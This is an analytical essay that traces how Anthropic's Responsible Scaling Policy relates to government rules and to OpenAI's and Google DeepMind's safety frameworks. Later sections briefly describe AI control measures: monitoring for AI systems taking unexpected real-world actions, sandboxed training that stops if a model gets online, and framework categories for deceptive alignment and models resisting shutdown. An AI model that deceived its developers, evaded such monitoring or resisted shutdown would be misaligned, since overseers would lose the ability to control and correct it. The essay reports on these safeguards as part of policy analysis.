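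Officials had probably been discussing the idea for a while, since a week is very little time for a government to read a company's policy, adopt its idea and rename it. They may well have heard it from Paul Christiano, whose framework Anthropic had credited in the RSP and who sat on the advisory board of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government also thanked the Alignment Research Center, his organisation and METR's former parent, among others, for contributing to the guidance. The British minister whom METR cited in its 2023 post is another link.

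The wording fits this route at least as well as direct borrowing from Anthropic. The guidance has a counterpart for each part of METR's template, from danger thresholds to outside verification, but none of the RSP's more distinctive features, such as the numbered levels borrowed from biosafety or the fourfold testing rule. Officials also gave fraud as an example of a risk that might need a threshold, whereas the RSP covered only catastrophes. They suggested that companies accept a risk once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard phrase in British health and safety law. The buffer thresholds are the closest match to a specific feature of the RSP, but safety margins are ordinary engineering practice.

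Anthropic also had a direct channel, because the government showed the document in advance to the companies that were publishing policies. The guidance doesn't record what any of them said about it, or which adviser suggested which passage. My best guess is that the British government would have asked about thresholds and pausing even if Anthropic had published nothing, because Christiano's circle was already advising the government. Anthropic could add proof that a leading company was willing to sign such a policy, which must have made the request easier to defend.

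The origins of the Seoul text are harder to trace because neither the commitments nor the press release names its drafters. They certainly reused official language. One paragraph repeats the eight White House pledges, partly word for word, and the sections on thresholds read like a firmer version of the British guidance. By then the drafters could also draw on several company frameworks. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Anthropic's Michael Sellitto did not mention the RSP in his statement. METR writes that it introduced the concept of such policies in 2023.

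### From promises to laws

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that encouraging legal requirements like those in the EU, California and New York was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do".

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The commentary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* urges the European Commission to explore other tests, including some based on capabilities. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published three weeks earlier, gives developers a recognised way to meet them. Signing the Code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

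A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security must write a framework with tiers of risk defined by what a model can do. The framework must cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It writes its own test of what is acceptable but must justify that test to the Commission's AI Office.

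In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories also recognise that they will often need "to adopt at least the state of the art". This may be the most important clause for a company that hopes to lead by example. If Anthropic shows that a stronger safeguard is workable, it may become part of the state of the art, and other signatories would then have to adopt something as good or explain why they don't need it.

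Anthropic signed the Code and, like other developers, could comment on the drafts. But independent experts wrote it, and some had ties to the British effort. Yoshua Bengio, who had served with Christiano on the Taskforce's advisory board, chaired one of the working groups. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had also contributed to the British guidance, was a vice-chair of another. Here too, the idea could have reached the Code through a small community of experts as easily as through Anthropic.

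California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic abilities, choose safeguards, protect model weights and use outside assessors. The framework must also cover models that only the developer's own staff use. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

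SB 53 does not set any threshold or require any particular safeguard. Its definition of a catastrophe has a far lower bar than the one in Anthropic's 2023 RSP. The law counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic's part in SB 53 is easier to see than its part in the Code. It endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before the governor signed it, and had been campaigning for laws that would make developers publish this kind of information. Its record on SB 1047, an earlier, tougher California bill, is more mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before harm had occurred. It then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

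New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped that ban when they agreed to bring the law close to California's. Anthropic did less in New York than in California. Jack Clark, one of its founders, criticised the bill as too broad while it was before the legislature, and the company expressed support when the governor signed it.

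A law that lets a state fine developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now responds to the legal requirements with public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap contains much more detail than the laws require, but the goals in it are explicitly not hard commitments.

### What compulsory frameworks can show about Anthropic's influence

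A company that publishes a framework because the law requires one is not following anybody's example. Frameworks first published after August 2025 in the EU, or after January 2026 in California, are therefore not evidence that companies voluntarily followed Anthropic, even if they closely resemble its framework. A framework published before those dates, or a safeguard that goes beyond what the law requires, would be better evidence.

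Even an early framework may have been written partly in anticipation of future laws. When the White House announced the pledges in July 2023, it described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", so companies knew from then on that regulation might be coming. Writing a framework early let them shape what regulators would see as normal, and it would make compliance cheaper later. Anthropic and its rivals both had these motives.

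The laws may still be an indirect effect of Anthropic's example. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy for 2026, thinks legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody does yet. In his experience of policy discussions, officials care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry down much. If he is right, a company that adopts a practice voluntarily gives legislators evidence that it is feasible, and the law can then bind rivals that would never have adopted it voluntarily. This could happen even if those rivals neither admire Anthropic nor lose job candidates to it.

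SB 53 fits his account best. Several large developers already had frameworks, so legislators could require them without adding much burden to the industry, and Anthropic backed the bill. The EU is a weaker case because the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before Anthropic had released any model. The EU would very likely have imposed some duty to assess and reduce risk without the RSP, which could at most have influenced the form of that duty. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also helped make the practice look normal in both places. How much credit Anthropic deserves for this depends on whether those two companies were following its example.

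Karnofsky thinks a requirement to have something like an RSP is a substantial part of the most promising regulation so far, but he acknowledges that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under defined conditions. The EU Code is a partial exception, since it bars signatories from proceeding with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it leaves that judgment to the signatories. He originally hoped that, if the political will was there, legislators would treat voluntary practices as a floor and build on them. The outcome so far is closer to his fallback, in which the voluntary practices are about the most that anyone gets.

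Critics of the RSP raised a more serious version of this worry as early as 2023. They feared that governments would copy its rule that a company may keep scaling until tests reveal a danger, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must show that their products are safe. Anthropic's example made the law weaker if legislators would otherwise have chosen the stricter rule, but there is little sign that they were about to. The vetoed California bill and the ban dropped from the RAISE Act suggest that resistance to stricter rules was strong for other reasons, although having a milder alternative available may have made it easier to give in to that resistance.

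## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a safety framework 90 days after the RSP, sooner than any other company, so a leadership effect should be easiest to find here. But some of OpenAI's safety practices predate the RSP. Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside experts tested whether the model could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and the Alignment Research Center tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI and Microsoft also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's deployment of any model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed.

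In an update for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board shared some features with responsible scaling policies, such as a focus on the most capable models and on adversarial testing. However, the board had no say over whether to train a model, which was where the RSP was most demanding.

### From the RSP to the beta

Anthropic published the RSP on 19 September 2023. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Mądry, in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. The team's jobs included writing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering tests for dangerous abilities, protective measures and oversight. OpenAI did not yet give any thresholds. On 6 December, Mądry told a US Senate forum that the document, by then called the Preparedness Framework, was still in development (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). OpenAI published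 a beta version on 18 December, nearly thirteen weeks after the RSP.

That is enough time to write the beta from scratch. It was 27 pages long, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), and many of its sample test results have an X where the percentage should be. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called it "clearly underspecified". OpenAI said it was adopting the framework that day, but the tests were only illustrations, and the company had not launched the scorecard it planned to use to record each model's risks.

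The team probably originated before the RSP, since OpenAI would otherwise have had to approve it, find someone to lead it and choose its areas of work within 37 days. Testers had also examined GPT-4 before its release in three of the team's four areas (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and self-replication). The framework itself may well have taken shape after the RSP. An early start for the team doesn't rule out Anthropic's influence, because Anthropic had announced its plans in March 2023.

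OpenAI certainly had the RSP idea in mind. In the summit update it explained that it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. This was a thin reason. In a footnote to the RSP, Anthropic had defined scaling to include algorithmic improvements, so the two companies disagreed about a label. But OpenAI evidently expected readers to compare its policy with the existing kind. (The surviving copy of the update already has the name "Preparedness Framework", unlike the announcement of the same day, so OpenAI may have revised the wording a little later.)

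### How much of this government pressure explains

OpenAI mentioned its July promises to the White House in the October announcement, the summit update, Mądry's statement and the beta. It made the October announcement one day before the British government published the companies' answers to its request, and presented it as part of its contribution to the Bletchley summit. The summit is therefore a very good explanation of the announcement's timing.

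It is a weaker explanation of the beta. By 18 December the summit had been over for more than six weeks, and the Seoul deadline did not yet exist. OpenAI had publicly promised the document but had not given a date.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Inflection had faced the same government requests as OpenAI, and none of them had a full framework when the Seoul summit opened in May 2024. Something besides government pressure must have made OpenAI quicker. But OpenAI differed from those four companies in several ways. It was probably Anthropic's closest competitor for researchers, it already had a working relationship with METR's predecessor, and it had the best-known model in the world. Anthropic's example could explain why OpenAI moved faster, but this comparison doesn't show that it does.

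### Whom OpenAI credits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) acknowledges other organisations once. It credits them with "contributing to action in this space", for example by publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, and encourages the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. The passage links to METR's explanation of these policies and does not name Anthropic. It must refer at least partly to Anthropic, though, because no other company had published a complete policy under that name.

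Mądry named neither Anthropic nor METR in his Senate statement. He presented the framework as growing out of OpenAI's own experience with releasing models gradually, and as another way to meet the July commitments. When the beta came out, he told Axios, "We really need to have science." In a February progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described the framework as part of its work on the promises it made at Bletchley and Seoul.

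OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 gives the company's clearest statement about the idea's origin, saying that its approach draws on Responsible Scaling Policies "first introduced by METR". OpenAI has an obvious motive to credit a non-profit instead of a competitor, but the credit is fair, because Anthropic had acknowledged METR's work in the RSP. By OpenAI's account, the idea came from METR and the obligation came from governments. Anthropic's adoption of METR's idea as company policy may also have influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI has not said so.

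### The two texts of 2023

| Element | Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 | OpenAI's beta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons first; self-replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy; a search for unknown risks |
| Levels | One safety level for the whole model, with ASL-4 still undefined | Low, medium, high or critical in each category, all defined at the start |
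| Testing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles |
| Early warning | A sixfold margin of effective compute | Forecasts of when a model will reach a level |
| Condition for release at the higher levels | Experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail | Risk is medium or lower once safeguards are in place |
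| Condition for further training | ASL-3 security is in place before an ASL-3 model is trained | Risk is high or lower once safeguards are in place |
| Security standard | Non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and states can do so only at significant expense | OpenAI's security team decides what is needed |
| Who decides | The board approves changes, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can overrule |

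OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy share the same basic mechanism. Each company would test for dangerous abilities, compare the results with levels it had set in advance, add safeguards, and stop if the safeguards were inadequate. But METR's template had this mechanism too, so OpenAI could have adopted it without Anthropic's policy.

Two smaller similarities are more suggestive of borrowing. Both companies put the scale of a catastrophe at "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage, and both tied their testing to growth in effective compute, which the British guidance did not mention. Anthropic had written that more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling of effective compute, and OpenAI adopted a similar rule for all its models. OpenAI's drafters could have taken these details from the RSP, from METR, or from ideas already common among people who worked on the subject.

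Both companies also judged a model's help with weapons against what people could already learn from textbooks and search engines. This similarity goes back to OpenAI's earlier testing of GPT-4, when testers made the same comparison and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research.

OpenAI's most important change was to score each model twice, before and after safeguards. The first score determined how much security the model needed, and the second determined whether OpenAI could release it or develop it further. OpenAI could still release a model that scored high for cyberattacks before safeguards if filters, refusals or a restriction to trusted customers brought the risk down to medium. Anthropic listed specific measures for an ASL-3 model, such as keeping records of use for at least 30 days and running automated detection on use by its own staff as well as its customers.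 OpenAI had more freedom to choose whatever safeguards worked, but it had to be honest about how well they performed.

Some parts of the framework were new. Anthropic had left misinformation to its other safety work, while OpenAI treated persuasion as a catastrophic risk. A model would reach the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI also promised an ongoing search for "unknown unknowns", a monthly report on risks to its leadership and board, safety drills at least once a year and independent audits of its test results. The framework's worked examples include the audits on the assumption that "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

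The two policies differ most in when they require a company to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that he liked OpenAI's separate thresholds for deployment and further training. The separation is sensible, but it also made the policy easier for OpenAI to follow.

If a model could guide someone with only an introductory biology course through making a known biological weapon, Anthropic would have had to stop training it unless its ASL-3 security was ready. OpenAI would have put the model at the high level, where it could have continued training but promised to harden its security and hold back release until safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI would have had to stop training only if the model reached the critical level, for example by being able to guide an untrained person, and safeguards failed to reduce the risk.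 Even then, it could have continued work that made the model safer.

OpenAI promised that its security would be ready by the time a model reached the high level, but it did not say which attackers the security had to stop, and it listed only measures that "might" be required. It also did not copy Anthropic's promise to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. It described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary.

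OpenAI's chief executive made the final decision and could do so without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that was supposed to review the evidence. The board could reverse his decision. The board's power mattered more than usual in December 2023, because it had dismissed Sam Altman a month earlier and reinstated him within days.

Anthropic's policy had gaps too. FAS considered both the policy and OpenAI's framework better than nothing, but underspecified, insufficiently cautious, and no substitute for public policy. FAS also used "Preparedness Framework" as its general term for such policies, so Anthropic's name for them had not become standard.

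### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI replaced the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. The second version has three main categories of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision.

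To enter the main list, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI placed less well understood dangers in a second list for research.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it failed the tests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused the company, because it had described the critical level in such extreme terms. The change brought OpenAI's list closer to Anthropic's, which had never included persuasion.

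The framework's structure also moved closer to that of the RSP. The beta had based decisions on one score for the risk that remained after safeguards. In the new version, OpenAI first asks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and then whether its safeguards are strong enough, as Anthropic does under the RSP. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the old scorecard had become the Capabilities Report and that the company was adding a Safeguards Report. Anthropic had introduced a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report six months earlier, in its October 2024 policy.

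This is probably the best textual evidence of borrowing between the two companies. OpenAI already had a document that served the first purpose, and changed its name to one almost identical to Anthropic's. In the same announcement, it thanked unnamed "industry peers" for their insights. But the borrowing concerns how a company organises its evidence, and it required very little of OpenAI.

OpenAI also added a competitor clause, which neither its own beta nor Anthropic's original 2023 RSP had contained in that form. The version of the RSP then in force did have a similar provision, which Anthropic had added in a footnote in October 2024.

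### New rules after a breach in 2026

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to show how it complied with California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation, as the EU code requires. European regulators deserve the credit for bringing back a category similar to persuasion, which OpenAI had removed a year earlier.

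Bigger changes followed that summer, when a security test of OpenAI's models led to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might be its first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI gave both developments as its reasons for strengthening safeguards during training.

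Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was pausing some frontier training.

At the same time, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, according to an update to Constantin's (2026) story, *OpenAI preparedness team*.

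On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made that judgment under the April 2025 framework, which still seems to be in force, since OpenAI does not appear to have finished the rewrite by early December 2026.

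OpenAI has described parts of a successor to the Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

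On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research through internal use to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models in an environment with no internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. The report also describes a mechanism for research workloads that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The November post describes practices and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

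These measures bring OpenAI closer to Anthropic's 2023 RSP than its beta framework was. Anthropic promised in that policy to monitor internal use of ASL-3 models for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". OpenAI put much more emphasis on that danger after its models caused an incident. By then, Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment and built its April 2026 policy around a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review. OpenAI's proposed safety documentation somewhat resembles Anthropic's risk reports, but OpenAI cites other industries as its model.

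### Whether OpenAI took on the costly parts

In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI accepted that it might have to stop developing a model, which was a real concession. But it set the stopping point at a level that no model was near, did not specify its security standard, and made no financial preparation for a pause. A company that wanted a reputation for having a safety policy, while giving up little in the short term, could have written much the same document.

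By 2026 OpenAI was taking expensive precautions, including monitoring that took up a fifth of computing power and a pause in training. OpenAI attributes both to its own breach and test results, which would have alarmed the company whatever Anthropic had done. Anthropic's example could have contributed only indirectly, through a commitment OpenAI made in 2023, when it publicly defined a critical level for cyberattacks and promised not to develop a model beyond it without enough protection. When Astra approached the revised version of that level three years later, outsiders could ask whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

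Anthropic's leadership therefore most plausibly affected the framework's timing and form. Without the RSP, OpenAI would probably still have created a Preparedness team and had something to present at Bletchley, but it might not have set out by that December the conditions under which it would stop developing a model. METR could have persuaded OpenAI to set out those conditions without Anthropic's help, though METR would have had no example from a competitor to point to.

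## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, 241 days after the RSP. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that both of its main rivals had adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI, which took three months, but generous for Google DeepMind, which took nearly eight. It is even more generous if adopting a policy means putting it into practice, because Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to have the framework in operation by early 2025.

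Google DeepMind had eight months to read Anthropic's policy and write a similar one, which was ample time, but it was also subject to several other influences during that period.

### The route to May 2024

Google DeepMind was working on tests for dangerous abilities before Anthropic had a policy. Its researchers and several outside co-authors set out the basic principles in a May 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. That October, responding to the British government's request for safety policies, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that it was developing tests in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help.

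A team from across Google DeepMind was also exploring a safety framework for future models. One option was to sort models into risk categories, with recommended safeguards for each. The company would assign a category before training by comparing the model's expected performance with that of earlier models, allowing a margin for error. The safeguards would apply by default, and anyone who wanted to relax them would have to ask an expert committee.

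This sketch was stricter in one way than the RSP, under which a model stayed in its current tier until tests showed that it was approaching the next one. By May 2024 Google DeepMind had switched to the RSP's order of testing first and adding safeguards when a model comes close to a threshold. Anthropic's example could explain the switch, but METR's template and the British guidance had the same order. Google DeepMind had also dropped the single category for the whole model, the part of the sketch that most resembled an ASL. Even the sketch came 38 days after the RSP, but Google DeepMind did not say when the team had started work on it.

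In the spring of 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published a suite of dangerous-capability tests and tried them on the company's Gemini models. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) write in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the framework built on this work, which included ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

Google DeepMind published the framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. The day before the summit, Lue (2024), in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, presented it as a contribution to discussions about shared approaches to managing risk. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, suspected that the company had rushed to publish something before the summit, and had heard that its safety team had better and more detailed plans. The text supports his suspicion, since Google DeepMind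 had not yet decided which safeguards to apply at each threshold.

### Whom Google DeepMind credits

Dragan and colleagues wrote in the launch post that the framework "follows the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". This was the British government's term, and Google DeepMind had answered a question under that heading seven months earlier.

The company's safety researchers were more direct in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described the framework as broadly similar to Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They were glad to have shown that the approach could work "for large tech companies in addition to small startups", acknowledging that the startups went first. This doesn't establish that the startups' example led Google DeepMind to act.

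A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lists other work on such frameworks: the British guidance and work by METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum. The forum is an industry body that Google set up in 2023 with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Part of its job was to identify best practices, so the companies also had a regular place to exchange ideas on the subject.

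An outside commenter, responding on a forum to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, complained that Anthropic had presented the RSP misleadingly. But the commenter thought the RSP had probably been a "substantial catalyst" for similar policies, including Google DeepMind's.

### Seven thresholds without matching safeguards

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is Google DeepMind's version of a capability threshold. It is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody added safeguards. The first version of the framework had seven:

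- one for autonomy, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware;
- two for biology, covering help for amateurs with known threats and help for experts with new ones;
- two for cyberattacks, covering the automation of attacks on poorly defended organisations and help for amateurs with severe attacks;
- two for AI research, the lower of which a model might reach by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher by automating the whole process cheaply.

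Under Anthropic's RSP, a single dangerous ability moved the whole model up a tier. Google DeepMind's framework had separate thresholds, so a model could cross one for biology and stay below the others. This is closer to OpenAI's use of separate categories.

The testing schedule is the part of the framework most likely to have been borrowed from Anthropic. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anthropic had promised tests at every fourfold increase and at least every three months, whereas the British guidance had no fixed interval.

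Google DeepMind planned to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a looser schedule than Anthropic's fourfold interval. The difference matters more than it first appears. Anthropic's tests were supposed to flag any model within a factor of six of a threshold, so a model just outside that range could grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. With tests a factor of six apart, the same buffer would leave no margin. Google DeepMind promised an "adequate" buffer but did not give its size.

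The framework also described five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice to a system in which people generally cannot access the model's weights, and four levels of safeguards for deployment. But it did not link these levels to the thresholds, so a reader could not tell how well Google DeepMind would protect a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had set a defined security standard for models with that ability and promised to meet it before training one.

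If a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put further development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It could therefore respond to a warning by testing again more carefully instead of pausing. That may be sensible when the original test was crude, but it makes the commitment much weaker than Anthropic's commitment to pause.

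Stein-Perlman noticed that Google DeepMind often used the word "aim" but never "commit". A senior employee, whom Stein-Perlman identifies as Rohin, replied under the post that the company preferred to try the framework out and fix any problems before making commitments. He said "deployment" meant release outside the company, which he called the usual sense among AI researchers. Anthropic's policy also covered internal use. Rohin added that Google DeepMind's deployment safeguards dealt only with deliberate misuse because the company expected that danger to appear before the danger of models acting against their developers.

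In practice, "exploratory" meant that the framework contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues accepted this, but argued that what matters is whether the work gets done. They had already tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities and published the results. This is a decent defence of the company's conduct at the time, but the framework gave outsiders nothing to hold Google to if that conduct changed.

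Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of very advanced AI, later criticized Anthropic in turn. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an interview Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, he called the RSP's strong wording a mistake and pointed out that Anthropic had since softened it. He said Google was "very paranoid about commitments", which made its word easier for him to trust. Shah was giving his own opinion of a competitor, but his point is harder to dismiss because Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than three months later.

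### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of the framework on 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit. It added the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and stated much more clearly which safeguards the company would expect at each level of danger. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by company researchers Shah and Farquhar (2026), claims that version 2.0 made Google DeepMind the first company with a section on misalignment in such a framework.

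Version 3.0, released on 22 September 2025, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025), it also extended safety reviews to models that might resist being shut down. The RSP had no equivalent to the manipulation threshold. Google DeepMind had been planning tests for manipulation since 2023, and the EU's code of practice, which covers the same danger, had come out that July. Either explains the new threshold better than anything Anthropic did.

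In April 2026, version 3.1 added lower thresholds for "significant" harm, below the "severe" harm of the CCLs. It also recommended stronger security for models that cross a misuse threshold, extending it to cover disloyal staff and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic had set a broadly similar standard for ASL-3 in 2023 and put it into effect in May 2025. Google DeepMind may have been catching up with Anthropic, but it may also have been responding to the EU's rules, which were in force by then.

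In the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed both changes but was less impressed by the new governance section, in which Google does not name who can block a release or explain what happens when its teams disagree.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Each CCL now has a security level, but it is only Google DeepMind's recommendation to the whole industry. A model might become good enough at cyberattacks to cross the threshold while its security is below the recommended level. Google can still go ahead if it judges the security adequate, for example because the security at least matches what other companies give similar models. It can also go ahead if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

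Rivals' conduct also affects release decisions. Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it offers such a model to the public. It may take into account that another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. Google's standard for acceptable risk can therefore fall if the industry's does, even though the review is still required.

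Google DeepMind says openly that its security recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. It recommends exceptional security for a model that could fully automate the work of its own AI researchers, but stresses that the whole field must take this on. In a public goods game, this would be an offer to contribute if the others do. Anthropic's original policy had ruled out this kind of reasoning.

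### Whether influence also ran from Google to Anthropic

Google DeepMind also claims some leadership. In 2024 Shah and colleagues wrote that the company's tests had informed the design of tests at other organisations, and that it was "setting the bar" on openness about them. They hoped other labs would do the same. Like Anthropic's claims, these come from an interested party.

Google DeepMind was the first of the three companies to make AI research a separate category of danger. Anthropic had only tentative ideas about this in 2023 and wrote a proper threshold for it in October 2024, five months after Google DeepMind. OpenAI added one in April 2025. The texts therefore offer a little support for the idea that Google DeepMind influenced the other two, but all three could have been responding to the same progress in AI.

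A more important similarity appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do alone. Google DeepMind had been issuing recommendations to the field for some time. The change brought Anthropic closer to Google DeepMind's position, but there is no sign that Anthropic was copying. Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* attributes the change to Anthropic's own experience with the old policy, and he had been pushing for it for about a year.

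### Google's record of keeping to it

The best-known dispute was over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, until mid-April. It explained that the March release was experimental. In an August open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments.

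The complaint was mainly about openness. Google DeepMind had not promised in its first framework to publish test results, or even to announce that a model had reached a threshold, so a late model card conflicted more clearly with its pledges to governments than with the framework. It later published a separate report on how it assessed Gemini 3 Pro under the framework.

It is also hard to show that Google has broken its own rules on testing. Shah said in the interview that the company does not always need new tests for dangerous abilities before a release, because progress is fairly smooth and an earlier model's results, plus a safety buffer, can be enough. Version 3.1 is stricter about new frontier models, which Google must assess before their first public release. For later versions, Google first checks whether the model's abilities have grown meaningfully. Shah's team can recommend against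 a launch, but Google's chief executive makes the final decision.

The framework does seem to have changed some of the company's work. Shah and Farquhar credit it with getting Google to develop safeguards well before it needed them. These include probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse and were complicated to build into Google's products. That work was a real burden, though a much smaller one than holding back a finished model.

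### Why the case is weaker than OpenAI's

Google DeepMind published its framework four days before one summit and revised it in the week before the next, whereas OpenAI published its own between summits, when no government deadline was close. DeepMind also had a longer record of its own research to draw on. Its testing schedule most strongly suggests that it borrowed from Anthropic, though it loosened the schedule and did not promise to keep it. It left out Anthropic's pause commitment.

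Google DeepMind's staff have been more willing than OpenAI's to compare their framework with Anthropic's by name. But they name OpenAI alongside Anthropic, and by May 2024 Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies without a framework. Being last may have put more pressure on it than anything in the RSP did. If OpenAI was itself following Anthropic, some of that pressure still came indirectly from Anthropic.

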